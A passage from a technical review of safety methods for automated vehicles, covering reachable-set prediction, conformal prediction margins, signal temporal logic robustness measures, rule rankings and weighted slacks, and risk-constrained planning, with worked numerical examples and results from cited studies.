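Koschi and Althoff tested this version on four drives of 17 km each between Unterschleißheim and Munich. A BMW computed the sets as it drove, in about 10 milliseconds per cycle on average. Over 29,818 planning steps, a planner found a collision-free path in all but a few situations. In one of these, the system had no information about who had right of way, so the set of an oncoming car extended across the ego vehicle's lane. It also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so only the circle bounded the cyclist's set. The planner ran afterwards on the recordings, because the authorities had not yet approved the car to drive itself. Other drivers never reacted to its plans, so the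 tests give little evidence of how the car would get through dense traffic.

The drives also show roughly how often the assumptions fail. Motor vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.03% of cases, but pedestrians exceeded their speed limit of 2 m/s in 5.8%. The assumption that cyclists were on the road no longer held in about 31% of their cases. Most breaches came from noisy measurements or gaps in the map, and they lead to needless caution.

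A real breach is worse, because the wrapper drops the assumption only after observing the breach. A pedestrian who suddenly starts running at the kerb is outside the predicted set before the wrapper enlarges it. Koschi and Althoff aim for "legal safety", which means that the ego vehicle does not cause accidents. If another driver cuts in illegally and the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision, the other driver is at fault, which may settle liability but does not prevent injury.

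### Limits learned from drivers

The traffic code leaves out much of what drivers expect of each other. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) learn some of these expectations from data and use them in a game between two cars, where the ego vehicle tries to stay clear and the other car tries to hit it. Solving the game gives each situation a value, which is the closest the cars will come within two seconds if both play as well as they can. A negative value means that the other car can force a collision.

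If the other car may do anything physically possible, a car driving normally in the next lane counts as a danger in the game, because it could swerve at any moment. Leung and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how quickly drivers let themselves close in on another vehicle. They fit this limit to recordings of cars weaving past each other on a highway, looking for the tightest limit that still contains what the drivers did, because a sufficiently loose one would also fit but exclude nothing. The method can learn from collision-free driving alone, which helps because recorded collisions are rare.

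In the new game, the other driver may choose the worst action that still leaves the ego vehicle able to stay within the learned limit. The heavy computation happens in advance, and the car only looks up the result.

Across a grid of possible positions, speeds and headings, the unrestricted game marks 10.9% of states as unsafe, and the learned version marks 9.8%. The reduction is modest but useful, because the unsafe region becomes narrower and a neighbouring car in its own lane is less of an obstacle. One simpler rule assumes that both cars brake fully, and another assumes that both hold their speed. Both rules mark about 12% of states as unsafe, yet they miss slightly more of the states marked by the unrestricted game than the learned version does.

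A check against real traffic is less encouraging. On collision-free recordings from US 101 in Los Angeles, the lowest value was −0.37 for the learned version and −0.38 for the unrestricted game, and the fifth percentiles were 0.23 and 0.24. The learned version was therefore hardly more permissive in the tightest moments, when a safety filter would intervene, and clearly more permissive only in comfortable situations, where caution does little harm. Collision-free recordings also cannot show whether it misses real dangers, and Leung and colleagues did not test it in a car that acts on its output.

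If another driver exceeds the learned limit, the assurance no longer holds. Unlike SPOT, the method does not remove assumptions when this happens. Leung and colleagues suggest complementing it with separate detectors for unusual behaviour.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a learned predictor tends to be, without changing the predictor. Engineers run the predictor on recorded traffic that it was not trained on and measure the distance between forecast and actual position, say two seconds ahead. Suppose they have 99 such errors, each from a separate encounter, and want a margin that covers the next error with 95% probability.

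Put the next error together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. That value is the margin. In general, with $N$ errors and an accepted miss rate $\varepsilon$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

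$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

The argument requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, so it suits a black box. If the 95th smallest error is 1.4 m, the planner adds 1.4 m to its usual clearance from the forecast position. Some run-time monitors apply the same formula to the margin by which a forecast satisfies a traffic rule.

If $k$ is larger than $N$, there is no such error, and Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set the margin to infinity. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 errors. A path needs more, because the car has to stay clear at every time step. The usual shortcut is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To cover ten steps jointly with 95% probability, each step may miss with a probability of only 0.5%. Then

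$$(N+1)\times 0.995 \le N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge 199.$$

With the 99 errors above, the formula would require the 100th smallest error, which does not exist. With 199 errors, the margin at each step is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual encounter can determine that margin.

The union bound is also pessimistic. It allows for the case where misses at different steps never occur on the same path, but a driver who brakes unexpectedly in step three will usually still be off the forecast in step four. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, avoids this bound by giving each recorded path a single score. The method divides the error at each step by the largest error the predictor made at that step in separate data, and the largest ratio is the score. With 99 paths, the 95th smallest score covers all ten steps at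 once, and later steps automatically get wider margins.

The 95% is an average over both situations and possible sets of calibration data. If merging makes up 3% of encounters, the forecast could fail in every merge and still meet the target. With 99 errors in each calibration set, about one set in twenty gives a margin whose true coverage is 91% or less.

### When the margin changes the traffic

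The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. This is a weaker condition than independence, but successive moments of one drive do not satisfy it. For example, ten forecasts a second over a minute of video produce 600 errors, all from the same encounter.

Using the margin can itself break exchangeability. Engineers record how pedestrians behave around the current planner and compute a margin from the prediction errors. The planner then keeps a different distance and pedestrians respond to the change, so the recorded errors no longer represent their behavior. Computing a new margin from new recordings changes the driving again.

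Binny and Dixit simulated this with three vehicles that avoid one another. The target was a miss rate of 10%, but with a single calibration, the margin missed 40.4% of positions. They then repeated the cycle of driving, recording and recalibrating, and retrained the predictor each time. After four rounds, the miss rate was 7.1%, and the share of runs in which the ego vehicle reached its goal without a collision had risen from 88.5% to 97%. Without retraining, the miss rate was 11%, the success rate was slightly below that of the single calibration, and the margins began to drift again when the process ran longer.

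With two vehicles, the margin calibrated once was too wide. It missed only 0.3% of positions, against a permitted 15%, and the ego vehicle sometimes got stuck. Recalibration and retraining again raised the success rate to 97%, but collisions rose from none to 1.5%, or three of the 200 test runs. The average error on old data does not show whether an outdated margin is too wide or too narrow.

Repeating the cycle on public roads would mean driving with an invalid margin until the process settles. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe. They start with a margin known to be large enough and limit how fast it may shrink. Let $r$ be the current margin, $q$ the margin that the latest recordings would justify, and $\kappa$ a bound on how much other people's paths shift, in metres,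 when the margin changes by one metre. The new margin $r'$ must cover the recorded errors plus the reaction to the change itself:

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|.$$

If $q < r$ and $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is $(q + \kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. For example, if the current margin $r$ is 2 m, the recordings justify a margin $q$ of 0.7 m, and $\kappa = 0.5$, the planner may reduce the margin to 1.13 m and must then collect new data.

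In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90% coverage target, this margin settled at about 0.78 and kept its coverage. A fixed margin of about 0.54 covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths. A path outside the margin does not have to mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, a reaction the predictor ignores. In a second test, with quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, including the methods without the correction.

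The guarantee depends on $\kappa$, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either derive from bounds on how strongly people react to the car or estimate from data. Nobody knows such a bound with certainty for real pedestrians.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin during the drive, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. It tolerates changing behaviour, but Prashar points out that it guarantees the target miss rate only in the long run. With a 95% target, 500 of 10,000 forecasts may miss, and all 500 could fall in a few minutes of heavy merging. Prashar instead widens the region for any road user whose recent errors exceed the bound. The amount of widening depends on an assumed formula in which errors grow as the ego vehicle gets closer, so this method also needs a model of how people react.

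Another approach is to fit the margin to the situation. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average amount by which an error exceeds the margin, and train a small network to choose the margin from the current distances and speeds. They tested it on simulated robots in pedestrian crowds, not on cars:

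| Margin | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% | 81.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| Adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% | 53.2% |

The fixed margin mostly stopped the robot from making progress and still led to more collisions than the adapted one. The high violation rate is consistent with the design target of roughly 99% safety, because that target applies to a single time step. If each step carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 80 steps is about 55%.

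*When Environments Shift* (2026) extends conformal regions for motion planning to environments that have changed between calibration and use.

### Caution and failure

For the car at 20 m/s, the reachable set covers 26 m of lane after two seconds. A conformal margin of 2 m around a single forecast would cover about 9 m, including the car's length. The ego vehicle can drive much more freely with the smaller region, but at a 95% target, if it meets 200 road users an hour, about ten of them will leave their regions, most of them far from its path.

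Raising the target quickly becomes impractical. To allow one miss in a million encounters, the formula requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters, all with the current planner. Mileage is a slow test of safety for much the same reason. Conformal margins suit everyday forecast errors well, but for rare and extreme behaviour it is hard to avoid an explicit assumption about what people can or may do. Leung and colleagues' learned limits fall between these two approaches. They exclude behaviour that the law and physics permit, but come with no figure for how often drivers will exceed them.

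The methods also differ in how easily a wrapper can detect a failed assumption. A car that crosses the centre line has visibly broken a specific rule, so the wrapper can respond at once for that car. With a conformal margin, one miss in twenty is normal, so only a run of misses shows that the calibration is out of date. The learned limits have no built-in warning, but a wrapper could follow SPOT and return to the unrestricted game for any driver whose measured acceleration falls outside the learned range.

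Like the RSS formula, all these bounds depend on perception. SPOT's phantoms can represent a cyclist the perception system misses, but only in an area the system has marked as hidden.

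## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

If a rule requires a following distance of 36 m, a car at 35 m and a car at 5 m both break it, and a pass-or-fail test treats them the same. A violation measure is a number for how badly the rule is broken. A planner needs one to choose between two bad options, and an engineer needs one to tell whether new software drives better than the old.

### Margins, minima and maxima

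Researchers often write traffic rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. Its basic unit, the predicate, compares a quantity with a limit, for example "the gap minus the required gap is at least zero". Engineers combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and specify timing with "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time window, as in "eventually within one second".

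Every formula has a robustness $\rho$, which is positive if the motion satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. For a predicate, the robustness is simply the margin. The rest follows from minima and maxima, in the standard definitions that Halder and Althoff (2023), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, also start from:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\text{not } \varphi) &= -\rho(\varphi)\\
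\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) &= \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))\\
\rho(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) &= \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))\\
\rho(\text{always } \varphi) &= \min_t \rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) &= \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $t$ runs over the moments in the time window. "Always" is an "and" over those moments, and "eventually" is an "or". "If A, then B" means "not A, or B".

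Suppose the required gap is 36 m, roughly the RSS distance at 20 m/s with $b_{min}$ = 6 m/s². Measurements every half second give gaps of 40, 38, 33 and 37 m, so the margins are +4, +2, −3 and +1 m. The robustness of the rule "always keep the gap" is the smallest margin, −3 m.

A more lenient rule is "restore the gap within one second", or more exactly "always, eventually within one second, the gap is long enough". The value for each sample is now the largest margin in the second that follows, which gives +4, +2, +1 and +1 m. The smallest of these is +1 m, so the drive satisfies this rule by 1 m, although it breaks the stricter one by 3 m.

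For the last two samples, the one-second window extends past the end of the recording, so the calculation uses only the samples that exist, which can change the result. If the recording had stopped after the third sample, the robustness would be −3 m, although the car restored the gap half a second later. A monitor in a moving car never has the later samples yet, so it has to wait for them or use a forecast.

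Robustness also shows how large measurement errors can be before a verdict might change. If every measured gap is wrong by at most 1 m, the minima and maxima also shift by at most 1 m. The −3 m verdict therefore holds for errors of up to 3 m. The +1 m verdict could be wrong if the last gap was actually 35.9 m.

### Depth, duration and recovery

The following table compares this recording (A) with two others. The required gap is 36 m in all of them.

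| Measure | A: 40, 38, 33, 37 m | B: 40, 33, 33, 33 m | C: 40, 38, 27, 37 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of "always keep the gap" | −3 m | −3 m | −9 m |
| Smallest gap as a share of the required gap | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Share of samples in violation | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Robustness of "restore the gap within one second" | +1 m | −3 m | +1 m |
| Shortfall summed over time | 1.5 m·s | 4.5 m·s | 4.5 m·s |

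The worst margin is the same for A and B, although the car in B never restores the gap. Neither the share of samples in violation, which can also serve as a limit in planning, nor the restoration rule distinguishes A from C, although the shortfall in C is three times as deep. Summing the shortfall over time distinguishes A from B and C but gives B and C the same value, because B's longer violation adds up to as much as C's deeper one. No single number covers depth, duration and recovery, so a report on a planner's driving should give at least two.

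Halder and Althoff chose the sum for their velocity planner, which they developed for an automated shuttle made by the supplier ZF. They replace the robustness of "always" with

$$\rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \sum_t \min(0, \rho(\varphi, t))\,\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. Their reason is a speed limit that the shuttle is about to exceed. With the standard definition, a plan that exceeds the limit briefly and then slows down scores the same as a plan that stays at the higher speed. A planner that uses the standard score has no reason to slow down again.

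### Scoring the response instead of the gap

"Always keep the gap" counts against the following car even when another car has just cut in. RSS judges the response instead. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated this part of RSS into STL. In words, their formula for two cars in one lane is:

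*Always: if the gap is safe now and unsafe at the next sample, then from that sample on, until the gap is safe again, both cars keep to the acceleration and braking limits of the proper response.*

Translating RSS into STL exposed cases that the prose definition does not cover. RSS distinguishes whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance became too short last. In continuous time, the two almost never become too short at the same instant, but a monitor that takes ten samples a second often first records both as too short in the same sample, so the STL version needs a separate clause for this case. It needs another for pairs of cars that are already too close when the recording begins.

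One recorded drive shows how the monitor works. A car moved into another car's lane about 20 m ahead of it. The gap became too short after 5.4 seconds but recovered at 5.7 seconds, within the 0.5 s response time, so the rear driver had done nothing wrong. After 5.8 seconds the gap became too short again, and from 6.3 seconds the rear driver should have braked at 4 m/s² or more but did not. The robustness is −7. The monitoring tool traces this value to the braking requirement at 6.4 seconds, and for an engineer this cause and time are at least as useful as the value itself. The rear car must therefore have been accelerating at about 3 m/s² at that moment.

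The standard definitions can also make a score as low as −7 impossible. Suppose the gap goes from 0.1 m inside the limit to 0.2 m outside it. The condition "safe now, unsafe next" then holds by only 0.1 m. Since "if A, then B" takes the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$, the whole rule can never score below −0.1, however badly the driver responds. The monitor that gave −7 presumably treated the condition as true or false, which the method allows. Anyone who writes "if" rules in STL has to decide deliberately whether to do the same, because a score limited by the condition can't show how bad the worst responses are.

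Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the monitor on 29 recordings of human drivers on highways, which contained about 12,000 pairs of neighbouring cars. The rule was broken by 5.9% of the pairs, or up to 12.3% if pairs that were too close from the start are included. The most common failures were weak braking and strong sideways acceleration. They conclude that people mostly comply with RSS if one assumes fast reactions.

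That assumption strongly affects the number of violations. In one busy recording, changing only the response time from 0.3 s to 0.5 s and then 2 s raised the count from 90 to 204 and then 606. When Hekmatnejad and colleagues also varied the acceleration and braking limits, the count ranged from 20 to 902. The driving was the same each time, so a violation count means little without the parameters used to compute it.

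### How well people keep the rules

Recorded human driving can serve as a baseline for a planner's score. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* applies two simple scores to the Waymo Open Motion data, a collection of 20-second recordings from six American cities. For a driver at speed $v$, the scores are

$$c_{dist} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{gap}}{3\,\text{s} \times v}\right), \qquad c_{speed} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{speed limit}}{v}\right).$$

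At 20 m/s the distance rule requires 60 m, so a gap of 45 m scores 0.75. The mean score over time, drivers and recordings is 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. More than half of the drivers kept the full three-second gap throughout, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. Speed scores below 0.75 were rare. The paper concludes from this that people seldom drive more than 25% too fast, but a score of 0.75 corresponds to 33% over the limit.

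The distance score leaves out vehicles slower than 5 km/h and ignores vehicles that are not heading in a similar direction. A driver with nobody ahead scores 1, which raises the mean distance score. The speed score leaves out vehicles below 80% of the limit, to exclude queues and parked cars. These vehicles would all have scored 1, so leaving them out lowers the mean speed score. Drivers still kept to speed limits better than to distances, despite these effects.

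The data also contain perception errors that make some vehicles appear to overlap. These overlaps are the main reason the number of drivers rises again at distance scores near zero. The analysis keeps these cases. It also uses only one of the ten samples recorded each second, so it can miss short violations.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), another study of Waymo recordings, reports that human drivers complied with a headway rule 85.9% of the time in 150 recordings chosen for their complexity. That figure is the share of time without a violation, whereas the 0.867 is the average share of the required distance that drivers kept. A planner's score on one measure therefore cannot be compared with people's score on the other.

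### Scoring what can still happen

Two cars drive side by side, each 1 m from the line between their lanes. Both may be driving straight, or one may be drifting towards the line. A margin based on position is the same in both cases, although only the drifting car is about to break a rule.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, propose a score that depends on what the car can still do. From the current state, they generate 1,000 possible paths for the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds and combine them with the recorded or predicted paths of the others. They then count how often the predicate keeps its current truth value, averaged over the time steps. If $P$ is this share, the model predictive robustness is

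$$\rho = \pm\frac{P - P_{min}}{P_{max} - P_{min}},$$

with a plus sign if the predicate is true now and a minus sign if it is false. $P_{min}$ and $P_{max}$ are the lowest and highest shares in the data for that truth value, so the result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the car is keeping its safe distance now and does so in 60% of the sampled futures. For this predicate, the shares in the data range from about 20% to 100%, so the robustness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If the car ahead is pulling away, the safe distance is kept in more of the futures, so the robustness is higher even at the same gap.

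Generating 1,000 paths for every predicate takes too long in a moving car. Lin and colleagues therefore train a regression model to estimate the score from current speeds, positions and distances, which takes about 4 milliseconds per predicate. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero, so that an estimation error cannot make a violation count as compliance.

They then added the score to a planner's goals and tested the planner on 100 scenes from German motorways. Its path scored higher than the human driver's in 88% of them, but in only 54% when it used the older, position-based robustness instead. Each planner was graded with the score it was trying to maximise, and the average improvements were similar, at 52% and 48%, which makes the comparison less clear. In Lin and colleagues' example, the new score led to gentler braking.

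The sampled paths spread evenly over a wide range of speeds and sideways positions, including manoeuvres that no sensible planner would choose, so the percentages of futures are not probabilities of what will happen. The score also stops reflecting the size of a shortfall if no path can restore the gap within 1.5 seconds, so a shortfall of 10 m then scores the same as one of 30 m.

### Why metres and seconds do not add up

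When violations of different rules are combined into one number, the ranking of plans can depend on the units. Suppose plan 1 leaves the gap 3 m too short, while plan 2 leaves it only 0.5 m too short but exceeds the speed limit by 2 m/s. Adding the violations gives 3 for plan 1 and 2.5 for plan 2, so plan 2 looks better. With speed in km/h, the speed violation becomes 7.2 and plan 2 scores 7.7, so plan 1 looks better. Taking the minimum instead of the sum, as STL does for "and", leads to the same reversal. Hekmatnejad and colleagues faced this problem with their −7, which is an acceleration but is compared with distances in metres. They treated the units as abstract.

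The usual remedy is to divide each violation by a reference value, so that the units cancel out. If the references are the required gap of 36 m and a speed limit of 20 m/s, plan 1 scores 0.08 and plan 2 scores 0.11. If the engineers instead divide by tolerances of 1 m and 5 m/s, plan 1 scores 3 and plan 2 scores 0.9, and the order reverses again. Somebody therefore still has to decide how many metres of gap count as much as 1 m/s of speed.

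A poor reference value can also leave a rule with hardly any influence when a planner adds its score to others. Lin and colleagues examined an older scheme that scores whether two vehicles share a lane. Its reference value had to cover vehicles many lanes apart, so the score was almost always close to zero in real traffic.

### Ranking the rules

Engineers can avoid setting an exchange rate between rules by ranking them in a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Halder and Althoff rank 32 rules for the shuttle, with physical limits and collisions at the top, safe distance 7th, red lights 22nd and smooth driving at the bottom. Their planner compares two plans on the highest rule first and moves down until the scores differ. It then chooses the plan with the better score on that rule and ignores the rules below it. Because it only compares scores on the same rule, it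 doesn't need to convert between units.

In one simulated scene, the shuttle waits at a red light with an ambulance behind it. Making way for emergency vehicles is the 6th rule, so the shuttle creeps over the stop line. In another, a car cuts in so closely that a crash is unavoidable. The best plan stops as fast as possible after the impact, even though this leaves the shuttle on a pedestrian crossing. The plan that keeps the crossing clear ranks last, because stopping after a crash is the 2nd rule and keeping crossings clear is the 24th. Anyone can check these decisions by reading the list, whereas checking them against a sum of 32 weighted terms is much harder.

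The ranking is also why their sum ignores positive margins. If extra distance counted, a plan with a 60 m gap would always beat one with a 50 m gap, and the planner would break any lower-ranked rule to fall further back. Because the sum ignores the extra distance, both plans score zero on safe distance, and the planner compares them on the next rule.

However, a strict ranking has a serious drawback, because the smallest difference in a high rule outweighs any difference in a lower one. If two plans tie on the first six rules, the planner will run a red light to reduce a shortfall in following distance by one centimetre for half a second. Rulebooks can also put several rules on the same level, but Halder and Althoff leave this to future work. In their tests, the planner took 30 to 94 milliseconds to find a plan.

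### Violations that the law permits

The shuttle that makes way for the ambulance still has a red-light violation on its record. In law, it may not have committed one. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish a violation, in which a driver breaks a rule, from an exception, in which the rule does not apply or another rule overrides it. They write the exception into the formula:

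*Always: if the car is at an intersection and the light is red, then it stops at the stop line, or a priority vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line.*

Without the second half, a monitor reports a violation whenever a car correctly makes way. These false reports can make real violations harder for a fleet operator to find.

However, a car that stays at the line and blocks the ambulance still satisfies the formula, because it meets the first half and the two halves are joined by "or". Manas and Paschke count such a car as failing the rule, but the formula as written only permits it to move, so an obligation to make way needs a separate rule.

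Even simple terms in the formula depend on parameters. "Stops" means a speed below 0.1 m/s, and "at the stop line" means within 1 m of it, so a driver who stops a cautious 1.5 m before the line violates the rule. The formula does not check whether the ambulance has its blue lights or siren on. Manas and Paschke's check returns only true or false, and each rule takes about 2.7 seconds to evaluate. They suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or pedestrian is present. If the perception system mistook a van for an ambulance, the exception would make it legal to cross on red.

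### Weights that imitate a ranking

Comparing plans rule by rule suits a planner that searches through a list of candidates. Many controllers instead minimise a single number ten or more times a second, so they have to add violations of different rules together. In July 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues, mostly at Torc Robotics (Daimler Truck's self-driving truck subsidiary), published a controller that approximates a ranking of the rules by giving them very unequal weights.

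The controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. In each time step, each tier has one "slack", the amount by which the plan may exceed the limits in that tier. The cost of a slack $s$ is

$$\rho_j s^2, \qquad \rho_1 = 10^8,\; \rho_2 = 10^5,\; \rho_3 = 10^2,\; \rho_4 = 1,$$

where $\rho_j$ is now the weight of tier $j$, not a robustness. A slack of 1 in traffic law costs as much as a slack of about 32 in comfort, so a large enough gain in comfort can still buy a violation of the law. Squaring also makes small violations cheap. A slack of 0.001 in the safety tier costs only as much as a slack of 1 in comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues state openly that the weights create a bias and not a strict order.

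The safety tier has the same units problem. Its collision rule compares squared distances, in m², while its road-edge rule uses metres, and the two share one slack. The controller is meant to keep other vehicles at least 3 m away. At 2.5 m, the collision rule needs a slack of 3² − 2.5² = 2.75. The plan can then also exceed the road-edge limit by 2.75 m in the same time step without any additional slack. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the values are not comparable and propose dividing each by its threshold.

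In simulations of the 150 Waymo recordings, the controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers and about 91.5% to 92% for two simpler planners. When all tiers had equal weights, the average difference from the humans grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all the weights to the highest value increased it slightly more, so the order of the tiers has a small effect beyond the size of the penalties.

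The controller nearly ties with human drivers on average, but it complied less often than they did with the rules that matter most, those against driving onto non-traversable surfaces (−2.9 points), speeding (−2.3) and leaving the drivable area (−2.1). Better headway (+2.6) and side clearance (+1.9) made up the difference. Hajieghrary and colleagues built the controller to put safety first, yet they judge it by an average in which a longer following distance cancels out driving off the road. The side-clearance rule is also so strict that the human drivers satisfied it only 55% of the time. Each percentage covers all time steps, including those in which the rule does not apply, so rules that seldom apply get high scores almost automatically.

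Including rules that reward imitation can change whether a controller appears to follow the rules better than a human driver. The full list of 25 rules contains two that measure distance from the path the human took. A replay of the human drive scores 100% on these by definition, while the controller lost about 10 points. On all 25 rules, the controller did worse than the human in 44 recordings and better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

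The controller also records how far it exceeded each limit in every cycle, relative to that limit's threshold. An investigator can learn more from this log than from the average. The controller relaxed the route rule in about 17% of time steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9%, the collision rule in 2.5% and the speed rule in 1.6%.

### Rules inside the training

A violation measure can also help train a learned planner. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each based on how a slight change in the path would change the training loss. The standard robustness is poorly suited to this. In recording A, moving the car slightly at any moment except the third leaves the robustness of "always keep the gap" at −3 m, so it provides no information for training about the other moments.

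Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, use smooth costs instead. Their planner, from September 2026, is a diffusion model, which generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. They add six rule costs to its training: collision, lane, speed, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. If $z$ is the size of a violation and $\sigma$ a reference value for that rule, each cost is a smooth version of

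$$\max(0, z/\sigma)^2.$$

For collisions, $\sigma$ is 0.5 m, so a shortfall of 1 m gives a penalty of about 4, and a shortfall of 3 m gives about 36. Training then divides each rule's penalty by its running average and multiplies the result by a fixed weight of 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress and 0.8 for staying in lane. Progress therefore counts almost twice as much as staying in lane. Ye and colleagues note that the weights cannot adapt to the situation.

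On the hardest test set of the driving simulator nuPlan, the planner's collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1 out of 100 and its overall score from 68.9 to 70.6, but its progress score fell from 92.7 to 90.1. On a broader test set, collisions also became rarer, but the loss of progress pulled the overall score down from 82.7 to 81.4. More training without the rules raised the collision score on the hard set to 88.4, so the rules account for roughly 3.7 of the 5.1 points gained. When Ye and colleagues added the rules but left out the division by the running average, which balances the rule costs, the collision score was 85.1, below the original planner's 87.0.

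The collision cost is also much weaker than RSS. The distance it requires is

$$0.5\,\text{m} + 0.8\,\text{s} \times c + \frac{c^2}{2 \times 4\,\text{m/s}^2},$$

where $c$ is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other. If both drive at 20 m/s, $c$ is zero and half a metre is enough. The cost has no allowance for sudden braking by the car ahead, which is the case RSS was designed for. A planner can do well on this measure and still follow far too closely.

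This planner has no safety envelope of its own, because no rule check runs in the car after training. It does estimate how strongly each rule influences the current path, which could help explain its decisions. However, its collision estimate is only weakly correlated with the actual collision risk over the next two seconds (rank correlation 0.16, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together).

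## Accepting a limited risk of leaving the envelope

A car that must never violate the safe distance can be unable to merge onto a busy road. Suppose the ego vehicle is merging between two cars, all three are driving at 10 m/s, and all can brake at 5 m/s². Their braking distances are equal, so each follower needs only the distance it covers during its response time. If the response time is 0.5 s for the ego vehicle and 1 s for the driver behind, the ego vehicle needs 5 m in front, 10 m behind and about 5 m for its own length, or about 20 m in all. If it is still driving at 30 km/h while the car behind is driving at 50 km/h, the gap behind alone has to be 26 m. In dense traffic, a gap that large often opens only after the merging car starts to move over and the driver behind makes room, but a strict envelope forbids the car from starting to move over before the gap exists.

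People do not wait for such gaps. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) analyzes recordings of merging traffic and finds that drivers were below the safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) cites an analysis of American recordings that classified only 39.83% of lane changes as safe.

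Too much caution can also cause crashes. In one of Bernhard's examples, the ego vehicle is turning left when the car ahead brakes. The ego vehicle brakes sharply to keep its distance, and an oncoming driver who did not expect this hits it. Bernhard also cites studies in which human drivers rear-ended automated cars disproportionately often.

### A share of time as the limit

Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, let the ego vehicle leave its envelope, but only for a limited share of the time. From the current situation, traffic can develop in many ways. For each possible future, they divide the time spent outside the envelope by the length of that future, then average over all futures according to their probability. The result is the violation risk $\rho$ (the letter now stands for risk, no longer for robustness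 or response time). The planner has to keep it below a chosen limit:

$$\rho_{env} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{time outside the envelope}}{\text{total time}}\right] \le \beta.$$

Their example has four futures, made up of steps of equal length:

| Future | Probability | Steps | Steps outside the envelope | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
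| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth future is shorter because it ends in a crash. The envelope risk is

$$0.3\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3\cdot 0 + 0.3\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.35,$$

and the same calculation for the last column gives a collision risk of $0.1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.05$.

$\rho$ is an expected share of time, so it can differ from the probability that a violation ever occurs. The chance that the car leaves the envelope at some point is 0.7, twice the envelope risk, because the three futures that contain a violation have a combined probability of 0.7. The chance of a crash is 0.1, twice the collision risk. $\rho$ also depends on the length of the future, since one second outside the envelope is 50% of a two-second future but 10% of a ten-second one.

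Bernhard and Knoll reject the more natural option of limiting the probability of a crash directly, because they put that probability at about $10^{-7}$ for human drivers. At that rate, a planner that samples possible futures would find one crash per ten million samples on average, and it would need many more samples to estimate the rate. Violations of the envelope are common enough to count with a few thousand samples.

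They still have a second condition, that the collision risk should be close to zero. When two plans spend equally long outside the envelope but one passes much closer to an oncoming car, this condition makes the planner choose the plan that stays farther away.

The definition works with any envelope, whether it comes from the RSS formula or from reachable sets, and with any method of choosing a path. A wrapper could therefore compute $\rho$ for the output of a learned planner. But it would need a predictor that supplies many possible futures, including how other drivers react to the plan, and the accuracy of $\rho$ would be limited by the accuracy of those predictions.

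The definition does not account for how far the car is outside its envelope. Bernhard and Knoll leave the severity of violations to future work.
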